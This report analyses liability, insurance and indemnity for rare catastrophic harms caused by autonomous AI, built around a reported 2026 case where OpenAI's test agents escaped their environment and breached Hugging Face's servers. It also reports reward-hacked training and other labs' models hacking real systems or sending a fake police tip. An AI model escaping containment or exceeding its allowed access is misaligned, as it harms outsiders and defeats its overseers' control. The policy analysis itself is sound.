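# Who pays for rare catastrophes caused by autonomous AI systems: strict liability, insurance pools and government indemnity

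## Why rare, very large harms escape ordinary liability

Liability law makes people and companies pay for the harm they do to others. It works tolerably well when the harm is moderate and the responsible party can pay for it, but badly for a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Nuclear power, commercial spaceflight and vaccines each raised some version of this problem, and legislators gave each of them special rules on who pays. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now raise it too. Their systems act with growing independence and can injure people who never dealt with the developer.

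### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack when the models left their test environment and reached outside systems. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to a later court complaint summarized in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

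The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, as Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported from OpenAI's technical account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16 while the company was still checking whether customer data was affected, reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets its users rely on. The damage was real but limited, and the only figure given here for OpenAI's cleanup is for computing time. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, put the computing time OpenAI spent on its investigation at $4 million to $15 million, but noted that OpenAI may have taken it from its existing research budget.

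Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that the Hugging Face community could build cyber defenses, and to release the full log of what the agents had done (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). The $100 million was a contribution to future security, not an estimate of the loss. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by July 27.

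In a statement of July 21, OpenAI (2026) accepted that its models had carried out the intrusion. It agreed to investigate jointly with Hugging Face, to let Hugging Face's security team use its models' cyber capabilities for defense, and to publish a technical report, which appeared on August 26. Neither company appears to have announced a deal since then on the $100 million that Hugging Face wants. *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026) reports that CNN asked Delangue on July 31 whether Hugging Face would sue without a deal. He said that it did not want to, and described a startup of about 200 people with neither the legal resources nor the will. In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in a deal that Fortune (2026) put at $13 billion. Nvidia could afford a lawsuit, but it also makes the chips on which OpenAI reportedly runs most of its models,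 which may make it less willing to sue.

The lawsuits so far come from third parties. On September 29 LASST, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI over the breach (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST wants a court to prevent a repeat, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California sued on November 16, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation, Stanciuc reports. None of these remedies would pay damages to Hugging Face. The fines could be trivial or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. Counting each of the 80 or so incidents that the state alleges would bring the total to about $200,000, while counting each misled user would bring it to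 far more.

This was an easy test of liability because OpenAI admitted what its models had done and could afford a $100 million claim. Yet more than four months later, there is no public sign that anyone has compensated the injured company. Forlini points out that the next vulnerable system might belong to a bank or a hospital, where the harm could be far greater.

### Negligence, strict liability, care and activity

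Public liability is legal responsibility for harm to people outside an activity, such as bystanders, rather than to customers or employees. Hugging Face was an outsider because it had no part in OpenAI's test. Customers and employees can bargain for a lower price, a higher wage or better safeguards, or they can walk away. Outsiders usually learn of the risk only after they have been harmed, so the developer has no commercial reason to count their losses among its costs.

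Internalizing a risk means making the party that creates it bear its expected cost, so that taking the right precautions is in that party's own interest. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) relies on much the same idea when it argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Two liability rules are meant to internalize risk in different ways.

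Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947): a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size). Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution.

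Negligence and strict liability would produce quite different trials on the facts of July 2026. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27 to suspicious activity by its agents, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, Sabin reports, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. A plaintiff in a negligence case would build on these warnings. OpenAI could answer that they look clear only in hindsight, and it already complains that California has singled it out over a problem that every major lab faces, which comes close to saying that its care was normal for the industry. Under strict liability the warnings would be irrelevant, because the plaintiff would need to prove only that OpenAI's models caused the harm and how much harm there was. Under either rule, a court would first have to treat the agents' conduct as OpenAI's own, and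 Forlini describes the law on that point as unclear.

The economist Steven Shavell worked out a less obvious difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A party can reduce the harm it does by taking more care each time it acts or by acting less often. A driver can slow down or leave the car at home, and a developer can monitor each test better or run fewer tests.

Negligence liability mostly affects how carefully developers carry out a risky activity, and has less effect on how much of it they do. Suppose one more round of hacking tests is worth $1.5 million to a developer but, even with every reasonable safeguard, exposes outsiders to an expected loss of $2 million, so that it does more harm than good. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing for that loss and runs the round. Under strict liability, it expects to pay the $2 million and cancels the round. A judge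 could in principle rule that the extra round was itself unreasonable, but would need to know what each round was worth to the developer, which courts seldom try to find out.

According to California, OpenAI lost control of its agents on at least 80 occasions. That number would suggest poor care if it came from a few thousand test runs, but mainly a great deal of testing if it came from many millions. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm in either case, so nobody has to establish which it was. But the rule may lead developers to test too little, because they pay for all the harm their testing does to outsiders and collect nothing for its benefits to them, such as what defenders learn from it.

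### The judgment-proof problem

Both rules depend on the injurer being able to pay. Shavell's later paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), examines what happens when it cannot. A party is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Victims then go partly unpaid, but Shavell was mainly concerned with how such a party behaves before any accident. Because it cannot lose more than it has, it will not take account of harm beyond that amount.

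Suppose a firm has $1 billion in assets, and its AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of harm to outsiders. Society's expected loss is one thousandth of $50 billion, or $50 million. The firm's expected loss is one thousandth of $1 billion, or $1 million, because a court can take no more than the firm owns. If a $10 million precaution would remove the risk entirely, it would save society $50 million in expected losses but save the firm only $1 million. The firm would therefore refuse to pay for it, even under strict liability with no legal limit on damages.

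In general, if *p* is the probability of the accident, *H* the harm and *A* the firm's assets, society's expected loss is *p* × *H*, and the firm's is *p* times the smaller of *H* and *A*. Once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, further harm doesn't increase the firm's expected loss. If the harm in the example rose to $500 billion, society's expected loss would rise to $500 million, but the firm's would stay at $1 million. The firm would buy the precaution only if it had more than $10 billion to lose.

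Large developers have more than $1 billion to lose, and they can lose it in other ways besides paying damages. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expects its handling of the July incident to affect the share price. *A* should therefore include reputation and future profits, which make the problem less severe for a valuable company. The problem remains, however, because shareholders can lose at most the whole value of the company, whether the harm is ten times that value or a thousand times.

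Negligence can give a firm a stronger reason to take precautions than strict liability does. If the firm in the example had $15 billion in assets and the $10 million precaution only halved the risk, society would still gain, because the expected harm would fall by $25 million. Under strict liability, the firm would expect to lose $15 million without the precaution and $17.5 million with it ($10 million for the precaution and $7.5 million in expected liability), so it would refuse. Under negligence, taking the precaution would also free the firm from liability for any remaining accidents, so it would spend $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $15 million. This advantage holds only if the court knows that the precaution was available and can tell that the firm left it out, which is a lot to expect with a new technology. A firm with $1 billion in assets would refuse under both rules.

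### What insurance can and cannot do

The natural remedy is insurance for the full $50 billion, but the firm will not buy it voluntarily. If the 1 in 1,000 chance is annual, a premium that just covered the expected claims would be $50 million a year, while the firm's own expected loss is $1 million a year. The other $49 million would protect potential victims. A judgment-proof firm is in effect already insured for free, at their expense. This is why proposals in this area often make insurance compulsory.

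Compulsory insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that a firm takes less care because someone else will pay for the harm. If the firm pays a flat $50 million premium whether or not it takes the $10 million precaution, the precaution saves it nothing. If the insurer can verify the precaution and cut the premium to match, the firm saves $50 million by spending $10 million, so the precaution is in its interest as well as everyone else's. Insurance can therefore restore the incentive to take care that the firm's limited assets had weakened, or remove what was left of it, depending on how much the insurer can observe.

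Another question, separate from how much cover the market now sells, is whether an insurer could carry such a risk at all. Insurance works because many independent, bounded losses add up to a predictable total. An insurer might cover 10,000 houses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance in any year of a fire that does $500,000 of damage. The loss from each fire is limited to the value of the house. The insurer expects ten fires a year and $5 million in claims. More than 20 fires will occur in only about one year in 600, so a premium of $1,000 a house, twice the expected loss, is nearly always enough.

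Now suppose that 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flaw in it causes $500,000 of harm through every business at once. The expected claims are still $5 million a year, and the same premium still brings in $10 million. But in 999 years out of 1,000 the insurer pays nothing, and in the remaining year it owes $5 billion. Insuring more houses would make total claims steadier relative to their size, but insuring more users of the same model only increases the losses in the bad year. Earthquake insurers have a milder form of this problem, which they reduce by spreading their business across regions, but that does not help much when every region uses the same model. The $500,000 figure is also optimistic, since the harm that a system connected to the internet can do to outsiders has no natural limit.

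Simultaneous failure everywhere is the extreme case. Failures in ordinary use would probably cluster rather than coincide exactly, because copies of a model work under different permissions and safeguards, and OpenAI ran its July test without some of the protections it applies to released models. One reason to expect clustering is that every copy carries whatever habits the model picked up in training. Sabin reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks by unintended means. The problem may also extend beyond one company's models. In the weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that some of their models had hacked real systems during testing.

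In the original example, $49 million of a $50 million expected loss falls on people other than the firm that creates the risk, and private insurance alone will not shift that cost back to the firm. The five main options for who should pay differ in how much of it they charge to the developer. Under strict liability with no upper limit, the developer would pay in full. Under an industry pool, developers would jointly pay claims up to a liability cap, a legal limit on the total damages for one event. Under government indemnity, the state would promise to pay claims that exceed a required amount of insurance. A compensation fund would pay injured people from a levy on the industry, without proof that anyone was at fault. If legislators left existing law as it is, the courts would decide who owes what, and victims would bear whatever the developer could not pay.

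## Relying on existing law and private insurance

AI developers can already be held liable under existing law. In every American state, people and companies must take reasonable care to avoid injuring others or damaging their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a developer owes this duty to anyone it foreseeably puts at risk, including people it has no contract with. If legislators changed nothing, injured people would sue for breach of this duty, judges would decide case by case what it requires of developers, and insurers would decide how much of the resulting liability to cover.

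### The case for changing nothing

Courts can apply a broad duty of care to technologies that no legislator foresaw. A study published in July 2026 examined 559 US federal court opinions in which AI figured in the parties' arguments. Judges had mainly applied existing doctrines instead of creating rules specific to AI, according to Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*. The legal scholar Anat Lior told the magazine that tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, is flexible enough to handle AI. However, few of the 559 opinions can have concerned agents acting on their own. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on who owes damages when such agents cause harm.

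Judges also rule after the harm has happened, when they can examine the facts, while legislators have to guess in advance. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, and withdrew it in 2025. A law based on a wrong guess can be hard to repeal. In 1957 the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability, as a ten-year measure. It now runs until 2065. Van der Merwe and colleagues think an industry would find it harder to influence many courts in many states than a single agency, although companies have long lobbied legislatures to rewrite tort law in their favor.

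On this view, insurers will offer cover as demand for it grows. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that fears about the insurability of AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Many existing policies contain "silent" cover, meaning that they don't mention AI and so pay for harm involving it as they would for any other. They expect "affirmative" policies, which name AI losses expressly, to grow from today's very small base just as cyber insurance grew into what is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone. Abraham and Sharkey also want courts to consider each kind of harm separately, so that difficulty insuring one kind of claim would not cast doubt on cover for bodily injury.

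There is certainly demand. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries. More than 90 percent said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

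Strict liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Many potential victims already have health, disability or home insurance. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability would make AI companies buy a second layer of insurance for many of the same losses. Potential victims would bear the extra cost, which might exceed the value of any gain in safety. The argument is strongest for ordinary injuries to customers, who pay for the developer's insurance through higher prices. It is weaker for people who buy nothing from the developer, and weaker still for a catastrophe that would exhaust the funds of the victims' own insurers too.

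### The Trump administration's position

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent also ruled out a government "liability shield" for AI companies that month and called the Hugging Face intrusion the responsibility of OpenAI's management. The administration's position therefore excludes both government indemnity and new regulation.

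On October 9 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and to "remedy any and all harm." Anthropic had just revealed that its models sent a fake tip to police during testing. The force threatened unspecified consequences, Eastland reports, and legal experts doubt that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough to back up its statement. The statement also can't give an injured person a right to damages, which has to come from the courts or legislation.

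Many supporters of developer liability don't accept the rest of the argument. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports liability but sees no reason for it to replace regulation. He cites the investor Mark Cuban's reply to Sacks that somebody still has to pass new laws or work out how the current ones apply to AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one, and see tort law as a stopgap and a supplement. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. This is close to a negligence rule, but it would settle in advance that developers have a duty to limit those abilities.

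### What a bystander must prove in the United States

Someone who sues a developer for negligence must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of loss for which courts award damages. Each of these is harder to prove when a model did something nobody told it to do.

Duty is fairly easy to establish when the developer was running the agent itself, as OpenAI was in July. When a customer is running it, the developer can argue that the customer was in control. Courts are often reluctant to hold one party liable for what another does with its product, and some have shielded gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse. An agent that defies both its developer and its user fits this pattern badly, because no person misused anything. The rule that employers are liable for their employees does not fit either, because a model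 is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law."

To prove a breach, the bystander must show that the developer was careless, not just that the agent misbehaved. The developer may have made the mistake when training the model months earlier, or when deciding how to monitor it, and the evidence will be in the developer's files. Geistfeld notes that many tort scholars think AI's opacity will usually make negligence infeasible to prove. That may be too pessimistic where good records exist. There were good records of the warnings before the July intrusion, but they became public only because the incident drew so much attention. Courts also consider industry practice, which helps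 a plaintiff if the developer has fallen behind its competitors but hurts if they all take the same risk.

To prove causation, a victim must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach. Someone whose bank credentials were stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved, let alone which one. The harm must also have been foreseeable, since courts generally refuse damages for harm of a kind that the defendant could not have anticipated. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells a model to make money, after which the model hacks into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted this, but a court could still find that the developer should have foreseen it. The defense that such conduct was unforeseeable is much weaker now than when they wrote in 2024, because several developers have since disclosed that their models broke into real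 systems. Existing law does adapt in this way, but the first victims of a new kind of harm may go uncompensated because it was not yet foreseeable.

The last obstacle applies however careless the developer was. American courts usually refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury to the plaintiff's body or property. A months-long leak from a gas storage facility near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses sued for the income they lost. The California Supreme Court ruled against them in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), largely because it saw no clear way to limit who could claim. An agent that disabled a payment network would cause mostly this kind of loss. The network's owner might argue that the agent had damaged its property, although courts disagree about whether corrupted data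 counts. Shops that could not take payments would probably recover nothing. Some states make exceptions for businesses that the defendant could have specifically identified as at risk, but these exceptions help least when the whole economy is affected.

Judges sometimes limit damages for very large physical harms too, reasoning that enormous or indeterminate liability would be unfair. American law therefore already limits liability in a way that resembles a cap, but nobody knows the amount in advance.

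Other kinds of claim are available, but none avoids all these problems:

- The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to anyone when an agent acted on its own.
- A few activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, carry strict liability because they are abnormally dangerous. Frontier AI development could conceivably join them, but courts seldom extend the list.
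- Product liability is stricter than negligence in some respects. But since the American Law Institute revised its guidance to judges in 1998, the usual test for a defective design has weighed the product's risks against its benefits, which Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes as closer to negligence than to strict liability.

Courts have also tended to hold that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical one. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida departed from this and let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot a mother blamed for her son's suicide. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026 (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, 2026), so no appeals court will set a precedent in that case. Most strong tort claims end in settlements, which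 is one reason courts can take decades to clarify the law.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union has gone further than the United States in adapting its law. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a manufacturer is strictly liable for harm caused by a defect. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity.

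The old 1985 directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, though the cap could not be lower than €70 million. The new directive abolishes that option, and manufacturers cannot use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. In most countries they can still escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defense could matter a great deal for AI models, because developers often find out what a model can do only after releasing it.

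The directive's main weakness here is the narrow range of damage it covers. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Companies cannot claim, and the directive excludes property used only for work, data used for work, and purely financial loss. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital could not claim for its repairs or lost income. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive for an intrusion like the one in July, and OpenAI could also argue that it was testing the agents and had not put them on the market.

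Claims outside the directive depend on each country's law, which often requires proof of fault. Under the proposed AI Liability Directive, claimants would still have had to show that a developer or user of an AI system was at fault, but courts could in many cases have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company that suffers losses from someone else's AI agent is therefore in much the same position as an American one.

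### How much insurance is available

A court judgment helps the victim only if somebody can pay it. Abraham and Sharkey are right that much silent cover exists, but insurers are now seeking permission to remove it. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests, CSIS reports. Two standard exclusions that took effect in January 2026 let insurers refuse claims for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms resulting from the output of generative AI, according to PropertyCasualty360's *umbrella and excess liability challenges in the era of autonomous tech* (2026). The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a broader exclusion, for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant would lose its cover even if the plaintiff only alleged that AI was used.

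These filings allow insurers to exclude AI, but not all insurers will do so. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to. Much silent cover may therefore survive, especially for physical injury, which ordinary business policies still generally include. But a policyholder can't count on keeping it at the next renewal, and an insurer that has just paid a large AI claim will have a strong reason to exclude future ones.

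Some insurers do sell affirmative cover, and a few attach conditions that could make AI safer. Beazley's underwriters, for instance, ask applicants how they govern their use of AI. CSIS reports that these policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per insured company. That would easily cover a typical malfunction at a medium-sized business, but it would cover at most 0.1 percent of the $50 billion loss in the earlier example of a judgment-proof firm.

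AI developers can buy more cover, but not nearly enough. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, though Semafor noted that sources disputed the amount. A $300 million policy would pay 0.6 percent of a $50 billion loss. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that the insurance industry does not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models.

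Anthropic acknowledged the same problem in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. It warned investors that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for harm from AI incidents and that insurers may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic one, according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Companies fill their prospectuses with warnings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so this warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover one claim, a copyright case that the company agreed to settle by paying authors $1.5 billion, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

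A developer without insurance can still pay a large judgment if it is rich enough. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it could in principle pay a $50 billion judgment from its own funds. But it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, and general tort law does not require it to set money aside for people it might injure. For harms on the scale of $50 billion, existing law may still give the richest developers a stronger reason to be careful than the insurance figures suggest, but smaller developers have far less to lose.

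Cyber insurance is an encouraging precedent for ordinary AI losses but a poor one for catastrophes. CSIS estimates that the cyber market took roughly 20 years to mature. Even if the market's whole $16.6 billion were available to pay claims, it would cover only a third of a $50 billion loss. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has also required its insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that severely impair a country's ability to function from their standalone cyber policies. Insurers could therefore meet most businesses' demand for AI cover, as predicted, and still leave rare catastrophes uninsured.

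### Who pays by default

Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms. Several developers promise to protect customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims over injuries, cyberattacks or the autonomous acts of an agent. CSIS reports that even large companies often accept these terms because only a handful of developers sell frontier models.

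A contract that caps what a developer owes its customer does not bind a bystander, who can still sue the developer directly. The cap matters when the bystander sues the business using the model, which is often the easier target because its name is on the agent that did the harm. Suppose a delivery company pays $200,000 a year for a model, and its agent, trying to clear a backlog, breaks into a city's traffic control system and shuts it down. The resulting crashes cause $5 million of injuries, and shops lose $45 million of sales because customers cannot reach them. In an American court, the shops would probably recover nothing. The injured people might win their $5 million from the delivery company if they proved that it had supervised the agent carelessly. The delivery company's insurer might refuse to pay because of an AI exclusion, and its contract with the developer might limit what it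 could recover to $200,000.

Of the $50 million in harm, the shops would then bear $45 million, the delivery company $4.8 million and the developer $200,000, or 0.4 percent. The developer would pay more if the injured people sued it directly and proved that it had been negligent too. If they couldn't prove that either company had been negligent, they would bear any losses their own insurance didn't cover.

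## Making developers strictly liable without a cap

Under strict liability, the injured people in the delivery company example could claim their $5 million from the developer without proving that anyone had been careless, so the developer would bear 10 percent of the harm instead of 0.4 percent. The shops would still bear their $45 million unless legislators also let them claim for lost sales. The law professor Gabriel Weil made a detailed case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

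### Weil's argument

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer omitted and that would have prevented the injury. There may be no such precaution, because nobody yet knows how to make a frontier model reliably safe. Not building the model would have prevented the injury, but Weil points out that courts don't count that as reasonable care. A developer that followed the best practice of the day could therefore cause a disaster and owe nothing.

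The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, stresses in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that a few laboratories hold the evidence victims need. Courts can order a developer to hand over documents, but the victim must first present a plausible case and then hire expensive experts. Strict liability makes most of this evidence unnecessary, though the victim must still show which model caused the harm.

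Weil expects developers that must pay for all the harm they cause to spend more on safety and to release risky models more slowly. They would have no reason to abandon a model that is worth its risks, because it should earn enough to pay for the harm it causes. As with the extra round of hacking tests, the developer would weigh its expected gain against the expected harm to outsiders. A regulator would not have to estimate either figure, and the developer probably knows more about both.

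Uncapped strict liability works only for harm that a court could make the developer pay for. Weil would therefore also require liability insurance and allow punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

### The common-law test for abnormally dangerous activities

Courts could adopt strict liability for frontier AI without waiting for legislators. The doctrine goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which an English mill owner had to pay after water from his reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine, although he had not personally been careless. Under the American Law Institute's current guidance to judges, strict liability applies if an activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if the activity is not in common usage. Many courts still use a 1977 version with six factors, including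 whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community.

A plaintiff could easily show that the risk is foreseeable, since developers warn of it. Showing that it is "highly significant" would be harder. A small chance of enormous harm can qualify, but a judge would have to accept an estimate of that chance without a record of deadly accidents to check it against. An engineered disease or a wave of traffic accidents would meet the requirement of physical harm, but the theft of private data would not.

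The requirement that care cannot remove the risk may be the hardest for plaintiffs to meet. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car carrying 20,000 gallons of a toxic chemical had leaked near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. A developer could make the same argument about many AI incidents. The warnings OpenAI received before the July intrusion would help a plaintiff prove negligence, but they would also suggest that more care would have prevented the intrusion.

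Whether an activity is in common usage depends on how a judge describes it. Many people use AI, but only a few companies train frontier models. Weil describes the activity narrowly, as training and deploying systems that are unpredictable and hard to control. Developers would point to the institute's commentary, which treats electricity transmission as common because the wires reach most homes, even if a single company runs them. By that reasoning, a model that millions of people use every day is also in common usage.

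Frontier AI therefore meets the foreseeability requirement and arguably the others, but a court could easily rule against the plaintiff on any of them. LawAI, a law and AI think tank, told Congress that courts may respond slowly because they can rule only on the cases before them. It recommended legislation.

### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures, published in July 2026. It avoids the common-law test by declaring the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers above a computing-power threshold would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which the bill defines by numbers of deaths and injuries, property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. They could not argue in defense that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

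Under the ARCH Act, frontier developers that contributed to the same model would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole amount from any of them. Suppose one developer builds a model, another extends its training, and the resulting model causes $50 billion of harm. A court finds the first developer 30 percent responsible and the second 70 percent, but the second has only $2 billion. If each owed only its own share, the victims would get $15 billion from the first and $2 billion from the second, leaving them $33 billion short. Under joint and several liability, the first developer would owe the full $50 billion and could recover at most $2 billion from the second. The rule protects victims if one developer goes bankrupt and another is rich enough to pay, but it doesn't help when a single company did all the training.

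Under the bill, a developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable harm caused by any copy or modified version in the five years after release. The bill sets no such limits for a developer that keeps its weights private. Both limits are debatable. A court deciding what was foreseeable would have to examine much of the evidence that strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary, and copies of the model will still exist after the five years end.

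The ARCH Act would exempt cloud providers, universities, end users and businesses that use or resell a model, but only from claims under the Act itself. Victims could still sue the delivery company for negligence, so the bill does not establish channelling, a rule that directs all claims to one party.

The bill would also void any contract that requires someone else to reimburse a frontier developer for liability under the Act. This is aimed at developers that shift their liability to customers, but the wording has no exception for insurance policies, which are also contracts to reimburse. A judge would probably infer an exception from the bill's stated purpose, but until one does, an insurer facing a huge claim could argue that it doesn't have to pay. A legislature could fix this by adding one sentence that exempts insurance.

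A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would let people sue for harm too small for the ARCH Act to cover, but under product liability law they would usually have to prove that the model was defective.

### When the developer cannot pay

The ARCH Act doesn't cap liability, but it doesn't require insurance and has no provision for a developer that goes bankrupt. The firm with $1 billion in assets would therefore still skip the $10 million precaution, and the victims of its $50 billion accident would receive at most 2% of their losses.

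Liability would extend to a company that controls the developer's day-to-day work on AI models, so a rich parent company could not avoid liability by running that work through a small laboratory. Passive investors and lenders would owe nothing. In a bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as chips or data centers, would generally be paid before injured people.

Weil's proposal would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, and they could not train or release a model without it. This would fill the gap in principle, but insurers now sell so little cover that requiring $50 billion of it would amount to a ban. Requiring only as much as the market offers would leave nearly all of a $50 billion loss uninsured.

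### The SAFE AI Act discussion draft

Members of Congress have proposed narrower changes. Senators Hawley and Murphy's bill on hacking would also cover the operators of agents and add criminal liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

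The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, comes closer to Weil's position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes its liability regime as ambitious and reports that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. On this description, the clause covers even small harms if nobody intended what the model did, whereas the ARCH Act covers any harm that is large enough, regardless of its cause. Hugging Face would have a much stronger claim under the SAFE AI Act. The victims of a terrorist who used a model to design a weapon might do better under the ARCH Act, because the model would have done what its user wanted.

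How much the clause would add to existing law depends on whether victims must prove fault, and its effect in a catastrophe depends on whether damages are capped. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, promises civil penalties, which punish the developer but don't by themselves compensate anyone. It also promises to let states adopt stronger protections, so a state could pass the ARCH Act as well. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the federal measures would take effect only after 18 months.

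### BP and the Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from BP's well into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, BP was strictly liable for the whole cost of the cleanup but only for the first $75 million of other damage. The cap did not apply if a company had been grossly negligent or broken federal safety rules. Under heavy political pressure, BP waived the cap within months and agreed to put $20 billion into a trust for claims and other spill costs. In 2014 a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent, so the cap probably would not have applied anyway.

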